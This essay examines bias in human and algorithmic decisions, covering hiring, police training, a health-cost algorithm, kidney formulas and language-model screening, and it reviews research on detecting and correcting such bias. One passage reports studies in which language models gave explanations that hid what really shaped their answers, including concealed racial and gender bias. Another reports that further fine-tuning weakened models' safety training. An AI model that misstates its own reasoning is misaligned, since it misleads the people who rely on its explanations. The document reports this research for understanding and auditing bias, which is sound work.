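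Lai and Lisnek tested another day-long course with 3,764 people in *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers’ Beliefs* (2023). Officers still knew more about bias at least a month later, but they were no more concerned about it and no more likely to use the strategies they had learned.

*Anti-Bias Police Training Improved Performance and Reduced Discrimination-Based Complaints Significantly*, from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, reports a more favourable result. Researchers scored videos from officers' body cameras before and after anti-bias training. Trained officers' scores rose by about 5% compared with untrained officers', and discrimination complaints against the trained officers fell by about 50%. The improvement in scores seems to have come mainly from better treatment of homeless people, so it is weak evidence about racial bias.

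### Can people learn to avoid shortcuts?

The effects of training against cognitive biases have lasted longer. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people either watch an instructional video or play a computer game that let them practise judgements and gave them personal feedback. One experiment covered the failure to see one's own biases, confirmation bias, and the tendency to blame people's character for behaviour that their situation explains. The other covered anchoring, representativeness, and the tendency to assume that others think as we do. The table uses figures from City, University of London's *Video games improve decision making*.

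| Training | Immediate reduction in bias | Reduction at least two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 25% | 19% |

Participants also improved on kinds of problems that the training had not covered. But they knew their judgement was being tested, and people may be more careful in a test than at work.

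In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge therefore disguised the test. Business students played the game and, in a seemingly unrelated part of their course, decided whether a racing team should enter a race despite a history of engine failures. The case was modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The data students first see cover only the races with failures and show no clear link with temperature. Adding the races without failures makes it obvious that cold weather is dangerous, but a student who wants to race has little reason to ask for those figures.

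*Debiasing Your Decisions*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that students trained to reduce bias were 29% less likely than untrained ones to choose to race. The effect was as strong in students trained at least 43 days earlier as in those trained 11 days earlier. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments in favor of racing. The test was a classroom exercise, but a much more realistic one than a questionnaire.

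Sometimes people don't need training at all, only clearer numbers. Suppose 2% of job applicants send in a forged certificate. A checking service flags 90% of forged certificates, but also 5% of genuine ones. The chance that a flagged certificate is forged is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

The chance that a flagged certificate is forged is easier to see in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single population. Of 1,000 applicants, 20 send forged certificates, and the service flags 18 of them. The other 980 send genuine certificates, and it flags 49 of those. So 18 of the 67 flagged certificates are forged, which is 27%. People who neglect base rates would guess far higher. The counts already reflect how rare forgery is, so nobody has to remember to allow for it.

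Gigerenzer and colleagues (2007) tested this by asking 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Only 21% picked the right answer from four options, slightly worse than guessing. After they learned to translate the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% got it right. People improve less without teaching. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved such problems when they saw probabilities, compared with 24% when they saw natural frequencies.

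Training against mental shortcuts may even reduce racial disparities. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a 16-hour course with 2,070 Chicago police officers. The course, which didn't focus on race, taught officers to notice when stress was making them jump to conclusions, look for evidence against their first impression, and ask themselves, "What else could I be missing?" For example, an officer who sees a teenager run away might consider that he is frightened rather than guilty.

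Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less often than untrained ones. They also made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, such as those for disorderly conduct, and 11% fewer arrests of Black people, with no change in arrests of other groups. They were as active as before and took fewer days off for injuries. The effects seemed to weaken over the year, but the estimates were too imprecise to show when.

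Chicago's course was longer than New York's, and the two trials measured different outcomes, so we can't be sure that the difference in content explains the difference in results. But the Chicago trial suggests that it may be easier to stop officers from acting on a first impression than to change the attitudes behind it.

### Why is awareness seldom enough?

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) asked students to rate themselves on various traits, then told those who had rated themselves above average that most people do this. Of these students, 63% said their own ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

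Pronin thinks this happens because people judge others by their actions but themselves by looking inward. A recruiter who wonders whether she was unfair will search her memory for hostile thoughts. She won't find any if a foreign name merely made the same experience seem less impressive. She will sincerely conclude that she was fair, and that a colleague who reached a different decision must be biased. Intelligence doesn't seem to help. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that people who did better on cognitive tests had slightly larger blind spots.

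Even someone who admits to a bias may not be able to correct it. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that people must also want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgement to adjust it. The recruiter might learn from a general course on bias that she probably favours locals, but not whether she should add two points or ten to a foreign applicant's score.

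Basketball referees changed their behavior after learning of their racial bias. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that referees in the National Basketball Association called relatively more fouls on players of a different race from their own. Newspapers reported the finding widely in May 2007. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), which they wrote with Devin Pope, showed that the bias had continued until the publicity and then disappeared. The league said it had not changed referees' training or incentives because of the study. But a betting scandal involving a referee broke two months after the first reports, and the extra scrutiny may have made all the referees more careful.

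The evidence from teachers is stronger because it comes from an experiment. Alberto Alesina, Michela Carlana and colleagues found that teachers in Italian middle schools gave immigrants lower marks than native pupils with the same results on anonymously marked tests. The researchers showed some teachers their scores on an Implicit Association Test about immigrants before marking, and others afterwards. The gap in marks was smaller among teachers who saw their scores before marking. In a second experiment, teachers with strong stereotypes responded to their own scores but not to a general message about bias.

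In the first experiment, the literature teachers' stereotypes had not been related to how they marked immigrants, yet they too raised immigrants' marks after seeing their own scores. Some of them may have corrected a bias that wasn't affecting their marking.

The referees and teachers had advantages that most police officers and recruiters lack. The referees learned about a specific error in a decision they made in public many times a night, and the teachers received their personal results just before they had to act. An employer could do something similar by showing each interviewer how their scores for each group of applicants compare with colleagues' scores for the same people. Whether the effect would last is uncertain, because the Italian teachers acted on the information soon after receiving it.

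### Can a better procedure replace a better mind?

A procedure can reduce bias even if the people who follow it don't change. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* (Glaser, 2024) argues that training people to correct biases they can't recognise is unlikely to work, and that limiting how often police act at their own discretion is a more promising way to reduce racial disparities. An officer who makes fewer stops on a hunch has fewer chances to act on a stereotype.

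In hiring, the best-supported change is the structured interview, in which interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and mark the answers on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) estimated that scores from structured interviews correlate with later job performance at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth (1998) found that the gap between white and Black applicants' ratings was smaller in structured interviews.

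A free-form interview can make predictions worse. Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson (2013) had students predict other students' grades. The predictions were more accurate when the students had only background facts than when they also held an interview. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers at random, and none of the interviewers noticed.

Interviewers should also write down their scores before they talk to each other. If *k* interviewers each have an error variance of *v*, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average is

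*v* × [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*] / *k*

Suppose each interviewer's score is typically off by ten points, a variance of 100. If four of them make independent errors, the variance of their average is 25, and the typical error falls to five points. If they discuss the applicant first and their errors become correlated at 0.6, the variance of the average is 70 and the typical error is over eight points. As with repeated runs of a model, averaging doesn't remove a shared bias.

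Comparing applicants directly can reduce stereotyping. Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman (2016) found that people who assessed candidates one at a time for a maths or verbal task were influenced by gender stereotypes, while those who compared two candidates mostly chose based on past performance. In some of the earlier tests, however, side-by-side comparison strengthened language models' preferences for women and for standard English. A procedure that helps human recruiters may therefore need separate testing before a firm uses it with a model.

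### When does hiding names help?

If recruiters don't know which group an applicant belongs to, that knowledge can't affect their decision. The most famous example of hiding this information is the orchestral audition behind a screen. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000) reported that screens made women about 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds and several times more likely to win the final.

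The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In the raw figures, women did worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse thought that screens had encouraged weaker female players to apply, so they compared how the same musicians did in both kinds of audition. This comparison produced the favourable results, but the numbers were small, and women did worse behind the screen in the semi-finals. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large margins of error and the semi-final result, but many later accounts left them out. Critics such as the statistician Andrew Gelman drew attention to these weaknesses in 2019. Screens plausibly helped women, but we can't tell from the study how much.

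Trials of anonymous job applications have had mixed results. In Gothenburg, Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans (2012) found that anonymous applications increased the chance of an interview for both women and people of non-Western origin. Women also got more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because employers could see their origin at the interview.

Anonymising CVs backfired in France. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) studied employers who had agreed to let the public employment service remove names and addresses from CVs at random. The table shows roughly how many applicants got an interview.

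| | Named CVs | Anonymous CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant background or deprived neighbourhood | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other applicants | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

The employers who volunteered were probably less prejudiced than most. When they could see that an applicant came from a disadvantaged background, they seem to have made allowances for gaps in employment or a lack of experience. Without that information, they treated a gap as a bad sign for everyone, like the model in the earlier example that had no data on who had been waiting for a work permit. Similarly, the more than 2,100 public servants in a 2017 Australian government trial were slightly more likely to shortlist women and ethnic minority candidates when they could see the candidates' identities, so hiding names would have reduced diversity.

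Hiding other facts can also make employers rely more on race. Many US states and cities forbid employers to ask about criminal records on application forms. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 invented applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers who had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Employers who could no longer ask about convictions apparently guessed from race, a form of statistical discrimination that hurt Black applicants without a record. Before an employer hides any information, it should find out whether its recruiters use it against disadvantaged applicants or in their favour, and whether they would replace it with a less accurate guess.

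## Is algorithmic bias easier to find and correct?

Courses and short exercises seldom change how people treat others for long. Correcting software looks easier, because a developer can rewrite it without changing anyone's mind. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. In the 2004 audit with names such as Emily and Lakisha, employers discriminated against Black applicants. In the other study, from 2019, a computer program put Black patients at a disadvantage. He found the program's bias much easier to discover and repair than the employers'.

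His argument has four premises:

- Researchers can question a model as often as they like.
- They can trace its bias to a cause.
- Developers can remove the cause without changing anybody's attitudes.
- The correction reaches everyone who uses the model, and it lasts.

He says little about whether corrections spread and last, except that software can be updated. He also attaches a condition, "proper regulation", which he thought the United States lacked. Under such regulation, developers would have to store the data they used to build and test an algorithm, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it.

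### The health algorithm

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated health problems. They choose these patients partly with algorithms that score how much help each patient is likely to need. Mullainathan says the algorithm he studied with Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli has affected about a hundred million people.

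At the hospital the researchers examined, patients with the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration. Black patients at the cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer programme by replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

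The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, because cost data are easy to get and sicker people usually cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they often find it harder to get care.

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions. One has medical bills of $12,000 a year, and the other, who can't easily take time off for appointments, has bills of only $10,000. If the cut-off is $11,000, even a perfect prediction of costs will exclude the second patient. The real algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both races, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the bias.

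The researchers then trained three versions of their own on the same information, changing only the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome that the algorithm predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected, but the share stayed well below the 46.5% in the simulation. Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* quotes Mullainathan as saying that the corrected algorithm selected twice as many Black patients as white ones. In the published figures, the change was smaller and white patients were still the majority.

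The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A version of the algorithm that combined predictions of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The correction's effect on patients is less clear. Mullainathan says many health systems accepted his team's offer of free help. But the 84% reduction comes from a test on past records, and neither the study nor his article measures who got into the programmes afterwards. In a 2021 guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues wrote that health systems were still using biased algorithms throughout their work.

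### How much easier is it to test a model?

For the 2004 audit, researchers had to write a large bank of invented CVs, fax them to employers and set up phone numbers with voicemail, and they worked for months before they had any results. The study of the health algorithm required only patients' records and scores. Mullainathan compares this to asking "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times.

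Companies can now automate audits too. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, describes one method. Language models wrote CVs that revealed nothing about the applicant's identity, then added one signal at a time, such as age or a disability. A ranking model compared every version with a job advertisement. An employer could repeat this test after each software update, which would be impractical with human recruiters.

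Their trial used 100 invented candidates, five jobs and nine measures of fairness or ranking quality. The candidates' scores and their chances of making the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every signal. But a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking and a measure of the ranking's quality gave borderline results. One of these results even came from CVs with no signal. So an employer that reported only one measure could choose one that it passed.

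In principle, algorithms also leave investigators more to examine. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, argue that developers must specify much that human decision-makers can leave vague. A manager can look for "a good fit" without saying what that means, but developers must choose a definite outcome for a model to predict, and an investigator can ask why they chose it. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this will help only if the law gives investigators the access they need.

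### How can an audit miss the bias?

In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which left few Black employees eligible. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1971 because the diploma had little to do with how well people did the work.

Suppose 60 of 100 white employees and 30 of 100 Black employees have the diploma, and the firm promotes everyone who has one and no one else. This rule makes the promotion rates differ by 30 percentage points, but a statistician who compares only employees with the same education will find no gap and wrongly conclude that the rule is unbiased. This mistake, called included-variable bias, is easy to make with an algorithm that doesn't use race.

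Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a method that avoids it. They first use all the available information to estimate what the decision is supposed to depend on, such as how productive an applicant would be. They then compare people from different groups who have the same estimate. For police searches, the calculation is

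chance of a search = group effect + *β* × risk of carrying a weapon

where *β* measures how strongly the chance of a search rises with risk. They applied it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York City, in which officers had to decide whether to frisk people for weapons. The table shows how much more often officers frisked Black and Hispanic people than white people.

| Whom the researchers compared | Gap |
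|---|---|
| Everyone the police stopped | 13 to 14 points |
| People with the same recorded characteristics | 3 to 4 points |
| People with the same estimated risk | about 15 points |

The usual method removed most of the gap because it adjusted for observations such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which hardly predicted weapons. The risk estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether the people officers didn't frisk were armed. Still, the gap remained large when the researchers allowed for errors of half the average risk.

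Researchers could test these human decisions because officers had to fill in a standard form after every stop. Part of the advantage that Mullainathan attributes to algorithms therefore comes from good records, which an employer could also keep about its recruiters. But researchers can easily rerun a model on the same case with only the person's race changed, which they can't do with an officer's stop.

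### Do people notice bias more readily in an algorithm?

An algorithm can also help people to see their own bias. Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge tested this in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024). More than 6,000 people took part in their experiments, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*

Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. They saw relevant facts, such as a star rating, and an irrelevant detail, such as the driver's photograph or a name that suggested the host's race. The researchers then showed them a summary of their own ratings, or of ratings from an algorithm trained on them, and asked how much the irrelevant detail had influenced those ratings.

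Participants saw more bias in ratings attributed to an algorithm, even when the ratings were secretly their own. They also did so when they could earn money by matching another person's assessment. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, by one of the researchers, attributes this to the bias blind spot. People can't see an algorithm's reasoning from the inside, so they judge it by its results, as they would another person. In the last experiment, participants were more likely to correct ratings if they thought an algorithm had produced them, and the final ratings were less biased.

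An employer could use this by training a simple model on a recruiter's past scores and showing her what it does. But the researchers had told participants which bias to look for, and people who aren't told may miss it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an experiment with a hiring algorithm that disadvantaged Turkish applicants, 54 participants noticed the bias and 76 did not.

Asking a language model to explain itself is even less reliable. Mullainathan complains that people construct explanations for their behaviour after the fact, and language models can do the same. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two early models example questions whose right answer was always option A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. Of 426 explanations for answers that followed this pattern, only one mentioned it. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found racial and gender gaps in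 models' hiring decisions, which appeared only when they changed the candidates' names and compared the answers. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had played any part.

### Who is allowed to test the system?

Anyone can pay to ask a commercial chatbot thousands of questions, but outsiders usually can't test an employer's screening software this way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI tools and that they all rejected him. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some of the rejections came within hours. A judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let him argue that the tools disproportionately harm certain groups, which doesn't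 require proof of intent.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim in Mobley's case against Workday. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the two sides still disagree about whether the software scored these applicants at all. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a group. Workday says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted or screened them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the plaintiffs' data contain no ages. With both scores and ages, a statistician could quickly look for a gap between older and younger applicants.

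Workday also argues that applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little because most applications fail anyway. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. The court has not ruled on these arguments and will hear them on 9 March 2027.

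US law gives outsiders uneven help. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on a practice's unequal effects. Individuals can still bring such cases, as Mobley did, but they have to obtain the evidence through the courts.

New York City goes further by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports daily penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. But enforcement has been weak. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies where the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations. Published audits can also mislead, as pymetrics's did by pooling jobs with different racial gaps. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers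 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. This gives them a reason to ask vendors for evidence before they buy.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes recruitment software as high-risk. Developers of this software must check their data for bias and keep technical documentation that regulators can inspect. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

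### Can developers find the cause?

The bias in the health algorithm had a single clear cause, the choice of costs as the outcome. Other causes are harder to isolate, even in fairly simple systems. Amazon built an experimental hiring tool that learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon made it ignore such terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and eventually abandoned the project.

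Mullainathan thinks Amazon should have learned from the tool and built a fairer one. He compares a biased algorithm to a Geiger counter, which people shouldn't blame for detecting radiation. He thinks the tool revealed that Amazon's hiring staff were biased against women. That may be right, but the tool could also have learned to prefer men because most past applicants were men, so people can't always tell from a model's bias what went wrong.

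Bias is even harder to find and correct in language models, because developers train them in several stages on enormous amounts of text. Itay Itzhak, Yonatan Belinkov and Gabriel Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage matters more for cognitive biases. They took two models that had already learned from raw text and trained each on two different sets of instruction-following examples, then measured more than 30 biases in the four resulting models.

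Models' biases were most alike when the models were versions of the same original model, rather than when they had learned from the same instructions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the first stage of training creates most of these biases and that later training modifies them. This is bad news for developers, because the first stage costs far more to redo. But the study's two original models were small and old, and social bias may follow a different pattern. In the comparison of ten open models, for example, post-training made most of them less favourable to older applicants.

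### Correcting social bias

Developers can correct a scoring model's decisions even if they don't fully understand the cause of the bias. Mullainathan suggests building in "fairness knobs". For example, an employer could select the top 5% of men and the top 5% of women. If men's scores were spread evenly between 60 and 100 and women's between 58 and 98, the cut-offs would be 98 for men and 96 for women.

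He also recommends telling the algorithm each person's race or gender, so it can learn where past decisions were biased and correct for that. This is the opposite of hiding names from a recruiter. With the linear bail model, for example, researchers needed defendants' race to remove the gap in risk scores.

These corrections are technically easy, but they may be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. With different cut-offs, a man who scores 97 could lose his place to a woman who scores 96, and he could reasonably complain.

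Bias also gets corrected only if someone wants to correct it, and a manager who doesn't care can ignore a biased model as easily as a biased recruiter. Human procedures, too, can be changed without changing interviewers' attitudes, for example by introducing structured interviews. The stronger argument for scoring models is that they follow a new rule exactly, while interviewers may drift back to their old habits.

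Language models don't follow instructions so reliably. Karvonen and Marks found that telling models not to discriminate removed bias in simple hiring tests. They then made the task more realistic by adding a real company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared only after these additions, even though the prompts still told the models to be fair. An employer that tested its instructions only in a simple setting would have concluded that they worked.

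Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models internally. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found a direction in these numbers that separated Black-associated names from white-associated ones, and another that separated men's from women's. They then gave every applicant the same value along each direction:

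new activation = old activation − (old activation · *d*) × *d* + *m* × *d*

Here *d* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and *m* is a neutral value. The dot product measures how far the old activation extends along *d*. If white-associated names averaged 3 along the direction and Black-associated names averaged −1, *m* could be 1, halfway between them. Everything else in the activation stays the same. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, with little loss of ability.

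An earlier attempt at this kind of edit gives some reason for caution. Researchers had removed the gender direction from word embeddings so that "nurse", for example, was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg (2019) showed that "nurse" was still close to other stereotypically female words. When a simple program sorted the most stereotyped words into two groups, it grouped 92.5% of them by their stereotypical gender. Karvonen and Marks's evidence is better because they measured hiring decisions instead of distances between words. But only someone with access to a model's activations can make their edit, so an employer that rents a closed model has to ask the developer to do it.

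Mullainathan's claim therefore seems right about social bias in scoring models, if their owners allow testing and want to act on the results. With language models, the advantage over people is greater for finding bias than for correcting it. Researchers can discover a gap in an afternoon, but they can't assume a correction that works on one prompt will work on another.

### Correcting shortcuts

Telling a model about its shortcuts can make them worse. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, advice reduced the models' preference for the first option but slightly worsened errors such as anchoring. This may be because only the advice about order specified exactly what to ignore.

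Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal activations as it runs. It reduced the share of biased answers by only 26% to 32%. Llama kept almost all of its general ability, while Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points on other tests when the researchers corrected its errors of judgement. The directions for the two models were almost unrelated, so a developer can reuse the method on another model but has to find a new direction for it.

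Research has found that people can sometimes improve an estimate by making several guesses and averaging them. Jhang applied this idea to models, asking for five estimates at once and a weight for how likely each one was to be right. For one statement about an invented birdwatcher, a model that had answered 2% when asked directly gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

The method brought no general improvement. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one of those effects was large enough to matter by Jhang's own standard, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using or ignoring those weights when averaging the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request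 itself had made the estimates worse. Telling a model to break the problem into short arithmetic steps almost eliminated the error.

Employers may do better to change the model's input. They can compare two CVs in both orders and average the results, or remove one applicant's salary demand before asking about the next. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier number from the model's input, whereas people can't forget a number they have just read. Employers can also use ordinary software for probability calculations. These precautions correct the decision but leave the model unchanged, and each works only against a shortcut that people already know about.

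Scoring models seldom need such precautions, because a fixed formula gives the same facts the same score, whatever their order. If the formula gives too much weight to a famous employer, a developer can see the weight and reduce it.

### Does a correction spread and last?

The best example of a correction that spread comes from a formula for estimating kidney function. Doctors base the estimate on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 1999, widely used formulas raised the result for Black patients, because Black participants in the original research had more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. A 2009 formula multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

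In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A white patient whose blood test gives an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same result would get 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and would have to wait until the disease got worse.

In 2021 a task force of two kidney organisations recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that did not use race. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas the following year, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to look for Black patients who had lost waiting time because of them. By early 2024 more than 14,000 patients had been credited with additional waiting time, about two years on average. The correction did not require changing doctors' attitudes, and it made up for some of the past harm. But the race adjustment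 had lasted more than 20 years, and it disappeared quickly once a single body with authority over every transplant programme acted.

The new formula isn't more accurate for everyone. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021) compared both versions with direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows the median error, in the units of the estimate.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
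| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5 and changed direction, so the correction made things worse by a standard of equal accuracy. It can still be justified, because Black patients had been getting treatment later, and an estimate that is too low tends to get patients treated sooner. Inker and colleagues also found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between groups.

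Corrections spread less well when competing companies own the systems, because each company's updates reach only its own customers. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three companies' software for identifying gender from photographs. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' new versions, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. But Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still misclassified about 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women.

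With language models, a correction can also go too far. The newer models that favour Black or female applicants may be one example. A clearer example came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had adjusted the system to show a range of people, and said it had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. It stopped Gemini generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

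Later changes to a model may also undo a correction. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 became more likely to answer harmful requests after further training on ordinary, harmless examples. They didn't test social bias, but the further training weakened the effects of a late stage of training that developers often use to reduce bias too. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents should therefore test it for bias afterwards, even if the developer already has.

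A model that selects job applicants needs new tests even if it never changes, because the jobs themselves change. Sarah Bana, who helped to analyse the pymetrics records, told HR Dive that employers should regularly let a random group of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. This would reveal good candidates whom the model wrongly rejects. But the employer has to pay for the extra interviews, and may see little reason to do so without a legal duty.
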